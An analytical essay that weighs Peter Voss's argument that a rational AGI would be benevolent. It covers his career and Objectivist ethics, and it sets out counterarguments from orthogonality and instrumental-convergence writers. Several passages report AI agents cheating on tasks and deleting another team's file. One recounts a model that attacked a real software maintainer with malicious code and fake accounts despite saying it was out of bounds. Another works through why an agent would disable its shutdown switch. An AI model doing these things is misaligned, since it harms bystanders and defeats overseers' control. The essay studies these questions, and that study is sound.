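# Peter Voss's argument that artificial general intelligence will be naturally beneficial

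## Who Peter Voss is and what he claims

Peter Voss is an engineer and entrepreneur who has been trying since about 2001 to build a machine with human-level intelligence. He argues that such a machine would tend to be benevolent because it would be rational. He considers people who misuse AI the larger danger, and therefore thinks most current work on preventing an AI catastrophe addresses the wrong problem.

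Voss defines an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a machine that can learn and reason across about the same range of tasks as a person. Narrow AI does one job. His usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s but could not play checkers. He told Intel's podcast *InTechnology* that the intelligence involved was that of its engineers. Voss does not think breadth alone is enough either. In Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, an interview that probably dates from the first half of 2026, he says a system must also pick up a new task as easily as a person does. In a call centre, an AGI would have to read the manuals, listen to some calls, start answering the phone, and know when to fetch a supervisor, just as a new employee does. It would have to learn continually and form concepts as it worked.

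Voss says that *large language models* (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, fail this test badly. The makers of an LLM train a neural network on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and do tasks. Many people now take "AGI" and "LLM" to mean the same thing, which Pei Wang, a long-standing AGI researcher, complains about in his online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last revised February 2026). Voss keeps the two separate, so his claim that AGI will be benevolent does not cover ChatGPT, and a language model that deceives its users would not, on his terms, be a counterexample. That makes his claim hard to test before someone builds the kind of system he means.

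The people he disagrees with mostly work on *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. They worry most about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI would pose this risk if a system more capable than people pursued goals incompatible with their survival or future prospects. When Intel's interviewer asked Voss about the biggest threats on the way to AGI, he said that much of the trouble with present AI comes from it not being intelligent enough, and that "increased intelligence will actually make it safer". He was not much concerned about direct risk from AI, but he expected sudden abundance to cause a large disruption, and compared humanity to lottery winners, who often cope badly with their money.

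Voss wants AGI largely because of the abundance he expects it to bring, so he would presumably count every year of delay as a loss. In The Troubadour Podcast's *Exploring the Future of Artificial General Intelligence with Peter Voss*, he imagines a single AGI that trains itself to the level of a cancer researcher with a doctorate. Its owners then make a million copies, which work around the clock and share what they find. He expects a machine costing perhaps $10,000 to replace a desk worker. This would lower the price of most goods and services but also, he concedes, cause massive unemployment. He also wants everyone to own a personal assistant that serves its owner's agenda and not a corporation's.

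### From electronics to AGI

Voss came to AI from business software. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*, a profile on the site of a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, he moved from Germany to South Africa at twelve, worked as an electrician on diesel generating sets, and worked his way up to designing electronic power equipment. In 1979 he founded Electronic Designs, which built microprocessor controls for industry. Three years later he started the Ohio Group, which supplied computer systems to medium-sized businesses. Its success came from an enterprise resource planning package, software that firms use to run their accounts, purchasing and supplies. The company grew to 400 staff and, according to Danaylov (2014) in *Peter Voss on AI*, listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange.

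The sale of the company left Voss free to choose his next problem, and he found it in the company's software. He told the podcast of the consultancy Earley Information Science that he was proud of the software but that it was "inherently quite dumb", because it crashed or did something nonsensical when the programmer had not foreseen a situation.

He then spent five years privately studying what intelligence is. He read philosophy, especially the theory of knowledge, and looked at how children learn, how human minds differ from those of animals, and what IQ tests measure. He also worked on a test of cognitive strengths and weaknesses, meant for South Africa and free of Western cultural bias. That work convinced him that metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and choose the right strategy for a problem, predicts general intelligence better than any other single trait. His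 other main conclusion came from comparing humans with animals. He told Earley Information Science that young chimpanzees are at first ahead of human children but then stop advancing because they cannot build abstract concepts on top of one another.

Voss had a philosophical theory of the mind, centred on reason and concepts, before he wrote any AI code. His ethics came from the same reading. This partly explains why he treats "more intelligent" and "more rational" as nearly the same thing, which many of his critics would not accept.

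He founded Adaptive A.I. Inc., or a2i2, to turn the theory into software, and then started Smart Action to sell the result to call centres. In 2013 he started AGI Innovations to develop a second generation of the technology, and in 2017 he started Aigo.ai, where he is still chief executive. Published profiles, including The Org's *Peter Voss* and AI and the Future of Work's *Peter Voss, AGI Co-inventor and CEO at Aigo.ai, On Making AI Smarter*, disagree about several of the dates.

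| Event | Dates on record |
|---|---|
| Stock-market listing | 1987, "after 13 years" (Lifeboat Foundation); seven years after the start (Danaylov, and Voss himself) |
| Sale of his interest | 1992 (Lifeboat Foundation); 1993 (Danaylov) |
| Start of Adaptive A.I. | 2001 (Danaylov, and Voss himself); 2002 (Lifeboat Foundation, The Org) |
| Start of Smart Action | 2008 (Lifeboat Foundation, Danaylov, The Org); 2009 (AI and the Future of Work) |
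| Departure from Smart Action | 2013 (Lifeboat Foundation); 2017 (The Org) |

Most of these discrepancies are only a year and are unimportant. The figure of thirteen years to the listing must be a mistake, since 1987 is only eight years after 1979. The better date for Voss's departure from Smart Action is 2013, because it fits his account that he sold the call-centre company before assembling a new development team.

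### How chatbots paid for the research

Voss has never had the budget of a large AI laboratory. He told Boom Room that since 2001 he has twice moved from research to commercial work. His first team spent five years building a framework that could think and learn to a limited extent, which he calls "proto-AGI", and then used it in call centres. The investors who came in did not share his wish to go on to human-level AI, and the company changed owners. A new team spent another five years "cranking up the IQ", until its investors also wanted a product sooner and a second commercial phase began. About eighteen months before the interview, Voss put the commercial business on hold to work only on AGI.

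The best-known customer is the American gift retailer 1-800-Flowers. Voss told Earley Information Science that the work there began with one company in the group and one question on its chat page, "where's my order", and spread to twelve companies, five channels and about a hundred applications. He says that it saved the group thousands of call-centre operators. The Atlas Society's *Peter Voss* cites the replacement of "thousands of call center agents" as a "proof point" for the technology. These are a vendor's figures, though none is implausible.

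When the host of The Troubadour Podcast asked whether his company's current system could be creative, Voss said not really, because his team had concentrated on products that follow the customer's business rules, and nobody wants a call-centre agent to invent new ones. A system that stays within a script can show that the underlying design is commercially useful. But it offers almost no evidence about how an autonomous machine would behave once it chose its own means, and the benevolence thesis depends on that behaviour.

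Voss also has money at stake in the argument. He sells an alternative to language models and raises funds for it. He promotes it largely by contrast with them, saying that statistical guessing is unfit for customer service, that his systems keep each customer's data separate, and that his approach will need far less computing power. On The Troubadour Podcast, he said that he had ten or twelve staff, wanted to hire another fifty, and was held back only by money. He ended by inviting listeners to help by spreading the word or "writing us a check". Aigo.ai would benefit if investors came to believe that LLMs are a dead end, and also if they came to believe that AGI is safe to build.

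Voss's commercial interest in AGI is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false. Danaylov headlined the 2014 interview with Voss's view that having more intelligence will be good for mankind. That was more than eight years before ChatGPT appeared, so his optimism cannot have come from rivalry with the language-model companies. But he was already in the business of building AGI, which gave him a commercial interest in it even then.

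### Who named AGI

Interviewers nearly always introduce Voss as one of the three people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence". By his account, after finishing his studies he came across others who wanted to return to AI's original aim of building thinking machines, at a time when the field had turned to narrow problems. They decided to write a book, and he says that he, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, tried out several titles before settling on *Artificial General Intelligence*. Voss especially liked the G because psychologists write a small *g* for the general factor that IQ tests try to measure.

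He dated this to 2002 when he spoke to Intel, and again in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Revolutionizing AI* (2025). The Atlas Society and the Lifeboat Foundation's profile of him give 2001. Work on the book may explain the difference, since Wang says the editors started compiling it in 2001. Sources also disagree on when the book came out: Goertzel gives 2005, Wang gives 2006, and *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), a summary of a 2017 post by Voss, gives 2007.

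Goertzel's account, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, leaves Voss out. He says that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing the book under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives, and he credits himself with spreading it afterwards. This does not directly contradict Voss, since several people were exchanging suggestions and each may well remember his own part best. But the two accounts differ on whether three men chose the phrase together or one proposed it and an editor accepted it.

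Whichever version is right, they were not the first to use the phrase. A few years after the book, someone pointed out to Goertzel that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had used it in 1997. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, Gubrud warned that tiny self-replicating factories "and artificial general intelligence" had implications far beyond the Pentagon's plans. He meant roughly what people mean by it now, systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever industry or an army would otherwise need a human mind. He feared an arms race in which whoever struck first would win. His subject was what governments might do with such machines, which is close to the danger Voss takes most seriously.

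Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel's circle later arrived at it without knowing his paper, and Voss, who belonged to that circle, had some part in the choice. Voss can safely be said to have helped popularise the term, but "coined" is too strong. His part in naming the field does not make him right about how AGI will behave.

### The company he kept

Voss has spent decades among people who take superhuman AI seriously, and he knew the argument that it would end in disaster long before newspapers covered it. He started out in Extropianism, a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human life and intelligence, and wrote an essay called *Extropy NOW!*. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, his interests still include nanotechnology, calorie restriction and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them.

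He also took part in SL4, a mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to discuss superintelligence and similarly drastic prospects. Yudkowsky later became the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Voss spoke at the Singularity Summit, the conference of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and appeared with him at a colloquium on the law of "transhuman persons". He also wrote a commentary on the institute's guidelines for "Friendly" AI, meaning AI deliberately designed to have goals that are good for people. Voss and Yudkowsky are acquaintances, and Voss has long disagreed with the Friendly AI programme.

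Objectivism, the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand, is the deepest influence on Voss's ethics. It treats reason as the only guide to knowledge and a person's own life and happiness as the standard of morality. The Lifeboat Foundation describes him as "mainly sympathetic" to it, and The Atlas Society, which promotes it, lists him among its authors. Voss believes that moral principles can be worked out by reasoning about what lets people flourish, and that a clear-thinking machine would find them for itself. He told The Troubadour Podcast that an AGI would come up with "very much objectivist principles" even if Rand had never written. The host, who ranks Rand with Melville and Dostoevsky, said he did not see that at all.

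## Why Voss expects a rational AGI to be benevolent

Voss's belief that an AGI would arrive at Objectivist principles by itself goes back at least to his December 2005 lecture in Florida, at the colloquium where he appeared with Yudkowsky. Rothblatt, Dedon and colleagues (2006) printed the lectures in *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*. Voss's official subject was the law, but he said little about it because he thought events would overtake it, and he spoke far more about how AGIs would behave.

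Voss (2006) explains that he had earlier spent a good deal of time asking whether one could build a moral system on rationality. Voss lists his own essay on the subject, *True Morality*, among the lecture's references. In 2014 he discussed Rand, the motivation of AGI, and intelligence and morality with Danaylov, who had him back a month later for a second interview, *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, on rational ethics and whether higher intelligence can make us moral. Put in order, his argument runs like this:

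1. An AGI will foresee the consequences of its actions, and of ours, better than people do, because it will think them through better.
2. Reason can work out moral principles, so a better reasoner will know better what is right.
3. Virtues such as honesty and integrity are by-products of rationality, so a rational agent will act on those principles as well as know them.
4. People often behave badly because evolution gave them survival instincts that get in the way, and an AGI will not have those instincts.
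5. An AGI will therefore behave better than people do.

Voss told InTechnology that people are not particularly good at rational thinking, which he called "sort of an evolutionary afterthought", and that a machine could be much better at it. An AGI would plausibly foresee consequences well, but foresight helps an agent get whatever it wants, and would help a poisoner as much as anyone else. Voss also told InTechnology that his company has to teach its system to think critically and avoid logical fallacies. If the machine's rationality depends on this teaching, so does its good conduct, and a developer who teaches it less well might produce a machine that behaves worse.

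The claim about evolved drives is also incomplete. A machine without fear and rage would lack some of the usual motives for cruelty and violence, but evolution also gave people sympathy, guilt and love for their children. In the lecture Voss says that an AGI will be naive in some ways, because it won't go through kindergarten, play with friends or have its dog die. Children learn to care about others partly through experiences like these. If an AGI has neither the cruel nor the kind parts of human nature, its motive for treating people well has to come from reason alone.

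### The Objectivist root

Voss's confidence that reason can do this comes from Objectivism. Ayn Rand held that things can be good or bad only for living beings, because only they must act to stay in existence. A plant needs water regardless of anyone's opinion. People, unlike plants, must choose to live and then work out by reasoning what their lives require. On this view, moral principles describe those requirements in general terms and are as factual as the principles of nutrition. In *Loving Life*, a book based on Rand's philosophy, Biddle (2020) argues from the basic choice "to be or not to be" to objective values rooted in human needs, and takes as a motto Rand's statement that the purpose of morality is to teach you "to enjoy yourself and live".

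Objectivists believe that honesty is in the honest person's own interest. Voss calls his version of this idea "Optimal Living", which the Lifeboat Foundation describes as maximising both the quantity and the quality of life. Someone who thinks this way would expect an excellent reasoner to be virtuous, provided it had a life to look after.

Voss says in the lecture that AGIs are very unlikely to desire life, liberty or the pursuit of happiness, because those desires are products of evolution. This claim fits badly with his ethics, a problem he does not address there. If values come from an organism's need to keep itself alive, an agent that is indifferent to its own survival has no values of this kind, and so no Objectivist reason to be honest. Rand made a similar point in her essay *The Objectivist Ethics*, where she argued that an immortal, indestructible robot could have no values because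 it would have nothing to gain or lose. An AGI would not be indestructible, but one that did not mind being destroyed would be in much the same position.

Voss could answer that the AGI would take human life as its standard, work out what makes people's lives go well, and act on that. But this assumes that it already has the goal of making people's lives go well. Somebody would have to give it that goal, which is roughly what alignment researchers are trying to learn how to do. Alternatively, he could allow that the AGI wants to live. Its virtues would then have an Objectivist basis, but he could no longer reassure readers that it won't seek life or power for itself. Voss briefly considers this possibility and says that AGIs which did want such things would be "quite capable of looking after themselves". He means that they wouldn't need legal protection, but people who worry about AGI could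 see the same ability as a reason for concern.

### When honesty pays

A simpler defence does without Rand and says that honesty is the best policy for almost any agent, whatever it wants. A small example shows how far this goes. Suppose an AGI trades repeatedly with a person. Honest dealing earns it 10 a round, and after each round the dealings continue with probability *p*. If it stays honest, its expected total is

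10 + 10*p* + 10*p*² + … = 10/(1 − *p*).

Cheating earns 50 once and ends the dealings. Honesty earns an expected 10/(1 − *p*), which is greater than 50 when *p* is greater than 0.8. At *p* = 0.9 an honest AGI can expect 100, twice what it would get by cheating. At *p* = 0.5 it can expect only 20, so it does better by cheating at once.

Foresight matters here in the way Voss suggests. At *p* = 0.9, a short-sighted trader compares 50 with 10 and cheats, while a far-sighted one compares 50 with 100 and stays honest.

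This result depends on the other party noticing the cheating, though. If they catch each cheat only with probability *d*, an AGI that cheats in every round earns 50 a round until the dealings end, for an expected total of 50/(1 − *p*(1 − *d*)). With *p* at 0.9, honesty still earns more as long as *d* is above about 0.44. If *d* drops to 0.1, cheating earns about 263, compared with 100 for honesty. If nobody ever notices, cheating earns 500, and it beats honesty at every value of *p*.

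A victim who notices but can't walk away, sue or hit back is no better off, because the dealings continue and the AGI collects 50 every round. The size of the possible gain also matters. If the AGI could take 1,000 at once, *p* would have to be above 0.99 for honesty to be the better choice.

Greater intelligence helps an AGI see what a long relationship is worth, but it also makes the AGI harder to catch and less dependent on the people it deals with. Voss counts only the benefit from foresight. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, however, remarks in a footnote to *General Purpose Intelligence* that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose.

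An Objectivist would probably say that this calculation leaves out most of the harm that lying does to the liar. Liars have to remember their lies, live in fear of exposure and often end up fooling themselves. These problems would be much smaller for a machine with perfect recall and no fear. Rationality does require an agent to be honest with itself, because self-deception leads to bad plans, but an agent can keep its own beliefs accurate while deceiving everyone else.

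### Whether intelligence limits goals

Armstrong mainly discusses the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean only how effectively an agent achieves its goals across varied situations.

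Armstrong acknowledges that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any mind. He sets such cases aside and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other goal. He argues in part that a critic who thinks some goal G is incompatible with high intelligence must believe that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design an efficient machine that pursues G. The critic must also believe that no training or evolution could produce one.

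Armstrong also argues from the variety of human goals, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. If we can build human-level AI at all, we could presumably build one with any goal that some person has had. High intelligence does not seem to narrow the range much. Armstrong's examples are scientists, including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological-warfare experiments on prisoners.

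None of this settles which AGIs people will build. Armstrong allows that the first ones will come from a specific team with specific methods and goals, and he mainly warns designers that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. Voss comes close to conceding this when he says in the lecture that there is little evidence that an AGI would be harmful to people by itself, "unless it is specifically designed to be." He adds that an AGI designed to kill the enemy would presumably have a different psychology from one designed to help people in their daily lives. But if an army can build an intelligent machine that wants to kill people, then intelligence isn't what makes an AGI benevolent. That leaves Voss with the weaker claim that developers who mean well will get a benevolent machine without much trouble.

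Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) also defends the orthogonality thesis, but starts with the case for Voss's side. Clever people tend to reason better about most things, so one would expect them to reason better about morality. Dung borrows an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and that most of the outstanding ones in Germany and Austria left. But many of those who left were Jewish and had lost their posts, which weakens the example.

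Dung grants that a superintelligence might know exactly what is right and be able to revise its goals, but argues that it would usually have no reason to revise them. Suppose a footballer wants his team to win. If that goal changed, he might join the other side, making his present team less likely to win. Changing the goal would therefore be a mistake, judged by the goal he has now. The same applies to a superintelligence whose only final goal leaves out morality, however well it understands ethics.

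The best reply open to Voss is that moral knowledge may itself motivate action. People who realise they are hurting someone often stop without first checking whether stopping serves some other goal. Moral internalism is the general view that a moral judgement necessarily has some motivating force. If this view is right and there are objective moral facts, an AGI intelligent enough to discover them would have some motivation to act on them.

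Dung considers this combination and rejects it. There are at least two reasons to doubt that it would rescue Voss's argument. First, some motivation may not be enough, since people sometimes do things they believe are wrong. Second, an internalist can say that a machine which remains unmoved is not making moral judgements, only accurately predicting what people call wrong. That might be correct, but the machine would be no less capable or dangerous.

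Voss's argument needs a tighter connection between morality and reason. *Supremacy reorganized*, a philosophy paper on moral rationalism, distinguishes two views. On the weaker view, moral behaviour is always rationally justified, but immoral behaviour sometimes is too. On the stronger view, reason requires whatever morality requires. Only the stronger view rules out a fully rational AGI that wrongs people. Even then, "rational" would have to mean responsive to moral reasons, and a developer could build a machine that is extremely good at achieving goals but not rational in that sense.

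The reply is also hard to reconcile with Voss's own philosophy. In Objectivist ethics, moral principles give people reasons to act because they have chosen to live. An AGI that had made no such choice could know all of these principles without being motivated by them, just as a farmer can know what is good for weeds without wanting them to grow. Dung has the stronger argument unless Voss can explain where the AGI's motive comes from.

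### Cheating by current models

Voss's claim does not cover language models, but they are the only systems on which anyone can check whether more capable AI behaves better. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The company repeated each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. One agent, assigned to free up space in a shared build cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

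The table combines rates from Gray Swan with those from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
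| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the same developer's previous generation, and OpenAI's flagship hardly cheated at all. Voss would predict this sort of pattern. If cheating were simply what capable agents do, the strongest models would have cheated the most.

But these models differ in much more than intelligence, because their developers trained them on different tasks, with different rewards and different efforts to discourage cheating. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol cheated far less than Gemini 4 Neon, which suggests that the developer's methods matter a great deal. Training can also cause cheating. InternetUA links the cheating to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching desired results, because a model can sometimes get the reward without doing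 the task.

Britain's AI Security Institute came to a similar view after finding cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's conclusion that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour, "and not just raw capability". The institute also warns that its monitor may miss some cheating, so its rates are lower bounds. Missed cheating could also skew comparisons between models, since a more capable model could look more honest partly because it is harder to catch, although nothing in the Gray Swan figures shows that this happened.

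Separating the effects of intelligence from those of training requires holding one fixed and varying the other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that came close to this by varying only what the agents had seen. The experiments used 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A cheating neighbour does not make a model less intelligent, so intelligence can't explain that difference. This is evidence against the idea that good conduct is a by-product of reasoning well, at least in language models.

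### The AGI as adviser

Voss also thinks AGI would do good by improving people. In the lecture he describes a personal AGI that is part assistant, part friend and part "wise oracle". When its owner was about to lose his temper, it would whisper in his ear to ask whether that was really a smart thing to do. Voss reasons that everyone ultimately wants people to be happy and live good lives, but that many short-term decisions, such as starting a war, have the opposite result. He therefore thinks an adviser that spelled out the likely effects would make its owner more moral. He admits that he has not explored the idea "to a great degree".

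Voss expects people to tell an AGI assistant their deepest secrets and to rely on it more and more, until they can no longer tell its decisions from their own. He welcomes this because he thinks users would take on the machine's rationality. He recommends James Halperin's *The Truth Machine*, a novel about a society where technology has made lying abnormal.

Voss also expects abundance to help. If AGIs do most work better than people can, he expects less poverty and desperation. People would then move up the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, from fighting for survival to thinking about how to live well. He says that societies become more benevolent as they grow richer, and that fewer people would hold grudges that might lead them to misuse a dangerous technology. He later told InTechnology that the assistant could run on a device like a smartphone, and might act as a psychologist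 for owners who found it hard to cope with their new wealth.

Advice of this kind could plausibly prevent a lot of the harm that people do by mistake. Someone who loses his temper usually regrets it, and might be grateful for the advice. But a successful swindler doesn't regret his swindles, and better advice would make him more successful. Wealth doesn't guarantee benevolence either, since Germany was one of the most industrialised and best-educated countries in the world when Hitler took power.

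Voss himself asks whether AGIs will be "moral amplifiers" that make bad people worse and good people better, and he leaves the question open. His wish for an assistant that serves its owner's agenda makes the question harder to answer. If the assistant helps its owner defraud pensioners, it amplifies a bad person. If it refuses, it has moral commitments that override its owner's wishes, which is hard to reconcile with Voss's view that AGIs are unlikely to have agendas of their own.

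Voss would want an AGI to refuse an immoral request. Even in 2005, he worried more about the owners of AGIs than about the machines. He argues in the lecture that an AGI without a mind of its own is more frightening than one with a mind, because a tool is only as moral as the person using it, while a mind "may well be benign, rational, and moral". That preference makes sense only if the AGI's own judgement is good, so his hopes for the personal assistant depend on the same unproven link between reason and virtue.

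## Why Voss rejects extinction fears and alignment research

Voss worries more about the owners of AGIs than about the machines because he expects the machines to want very little for themselves. In the 2005 lecture that Rothblatt and colleagues printed, he calls it "just plain wrong" to think that AGIs have an inherent tendency to be evil, an idea he associates with films. Most alignment researchers would agree with him, but they fear a machine that harms people without malice while pursuing some ordinary goal.

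Voss has a low opinion of alignment research and titled one of his essays *AI Safety Research: A Road to Nowhere*. He argues that an AGI will have no agenda of its own, that catastrophic misalignment would be a gross failure of intelligence, and that developers have commercial reasons to build what their customers want.

### No agenda unless someone designs one in

In the lecture, Voss says an AGI will have a mind of its own "in some very important sense" but won't want to do anything with its life unless its designers make it want to. They have little reason to do that, because people want machines that work for them.

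The usual objection is that an assigned task is enough to give an AI a dangerous agenda. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve that goal. Bostrom had already given an example in a 2002 article on existential risks, in which a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Voss cites this article in his lecture, but he does so when discussing the danger of biotechnology in the hands of criminals and terrorists.

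An AGI could have a reason to prevent its own shutdown even without a survival instinct. Suppose it scores 100 points for finishing a task, whatever the task is, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 95. If it disables the switch, and the effort of doing so subtracts 1 point, its expected score is 99. It will leave the switch alone only if it also counts tampering as a loss of more than 4 points, and somebody has to give it that preference.

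This objection is weak for small tasks but stronger for large ones. An AGI answering a five-minute customer call gains almost nothing from extra computers or from staying switched on afterwards. But Voss hopes for a million copies of an AGI working around the clock to cure cancer. More laboratories, money and computers would help them, and a shutdown would set them back. The objection also assumes that the AGI compares plans mainly by how well they serve the task. Designers might be able to build an AGI that doesn't do this, but they would have to do so deliberately, so Voss can't rely on the AGI having no agenda by default.

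### Misalignment as a failure of intelligence

Voss's best reply to Bostrom's example is that any intelligent machine would understand that a person who asks for help with a mathematical problem does not want to be killed to get the answer. In the lecture he says that people who learn a rule against hurting others also understand that it has an exception for self-defence, because intelligence takes account of context. He expects an AGI to do the same.

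This works well against stories about machines that take orders too literally. The computer scientist Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, also disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build into an AI. Davis suggests choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A superintelligence that had read their biographies could apply this rule quite well.

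But understanding what people want is different from pursuing it. A con artist has to understand his victims' wishes very well. Davis's rule would restrain a machine that already wanted to obey it, but the developer would still have to make the machine want to. Voss needs to show that an AGI's understanding will control what it does.

An accident in Britain let researchers look for a gap between the two in language models. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people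 and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

If the model had misunderstood the situation, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run with simulated responses. They stopped the model just before it submitted the code, then edited its summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

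After an average of about four edits, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Voss might blame bad reasoning, and the model did make many reasoning errors. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. But all the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had only been careless, some should have favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers think it may have engaged in motivated reasoning, in which case a more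 intelligent model might just produce more convincing justifications.

The replays are imperfect evidence because their maintainer was simulated. A model might have correctly suspected this and acted on the suspicion, even while answering the direct question as though the person were real. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. Such a suspicion can't excuse the original attack, because its target was a real person.

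Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The seventh, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse. Voss would expect more intelligent models to behave better, but the researchers think the improvement may partly come from Opus 5.5's greater awareness that it might be in an alignment test. Bad conduct also isn't universal, since *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models.

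Voss doesn't regard language models as AGI, so he can say that his own kind of machine would act on what it knows. The incident doesn't refute that, but it shows that a system can give the right answer about harm and still cause it, so he needs an argument that his design would prevent this.

### What customers want

Voss also relies on commercial motives. People want machines that "create value for us", as he puts it in the lecture, and a company that sold a treacherous assistant would soon lose its customers. This does protect against faults that customers can see. Aviation, for example, is very safe partly because airlines don't want to buy unsafe planes.

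However, a developer can't train a machine directly on whether it really helped. The developer has to reward something measurable, such as passing tests or getting good ratings. Suppose a programming assistant can get full marks either by fixing a fault or by altering the test that detects it. If the grader doesn't notice the difference, training rewards both equally. Altering the test may be much easier, so a developer who wanted to sell honest work can accidentally train the assistant to cheat. In Gray Swan's tests, models from companies with strong commercial reasons to please their customers cheated at rates from under 1% to over 60%.

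An AI system can also harm people who aren't its customers. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted was not a customer in the exercise and had no say in the model's training or testing. An AGI that served its buyers perfectly while harming everyone else would still sell very well.

### Misuse and the mindless tool

Voss worries most about buyers who will want to do harm. He says in the lecture that technology gives individuals and small groups more and more ways to inflict great damage, and that AGI in the wrong hands is a much bigger concern than AGI by itself. So he fears a mindless AGI more than one with a mind of its own. That preference is hard to reconcile with his claim that AGIs will have no agenda, since an AGI that refused to help a poisoner would have to care about something besides its owner's wishes.

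The most sensible way to reconcile the two claims is to say that an AGI can have standards without having projects. An accountant may have no plans for a client's business and still refuse to falsify the accounts. Voss may mean something like this, but if designers supply the standards, they are doing alignment work, and if the AGI is supposed to find the standards by reasoning, Voss is relying on the benevolence argument again. Standards can also lead to projects. An AGI committed strongly enough to preventing harm might resist being switched off while doing so.

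Voss's wish for everyone to have a personal AGI makes reliable refusals more important. If one person in 100,000 would use an AGI to attempt mass murder, a billion owners would include 10,000 such people, and all of their assistants would have to refuse. Voss expects AGI to help with defence too, by providing tools to prevent disasters or by protecting people directly. That would help less where attack is much easier than defence, as with an engineered disease that spread faster than anyone could manufacture a vaccine.

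Voss could therefore be right that misuse is the larger danger and still be wrong to dismiss alignment research, because alignment includes making a machine that helps an honest chemist but not a poisoner, even one who lies about what he wants.

### The dispute over Friendly AI

Voss was already arguing about this with Yudkowsky's circle in the early 2000s. The Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) gave the background to the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, which recommended design features that developers might soon need to include for later systems to be safe. The institute asked for comments, and Voss was among those who responded.

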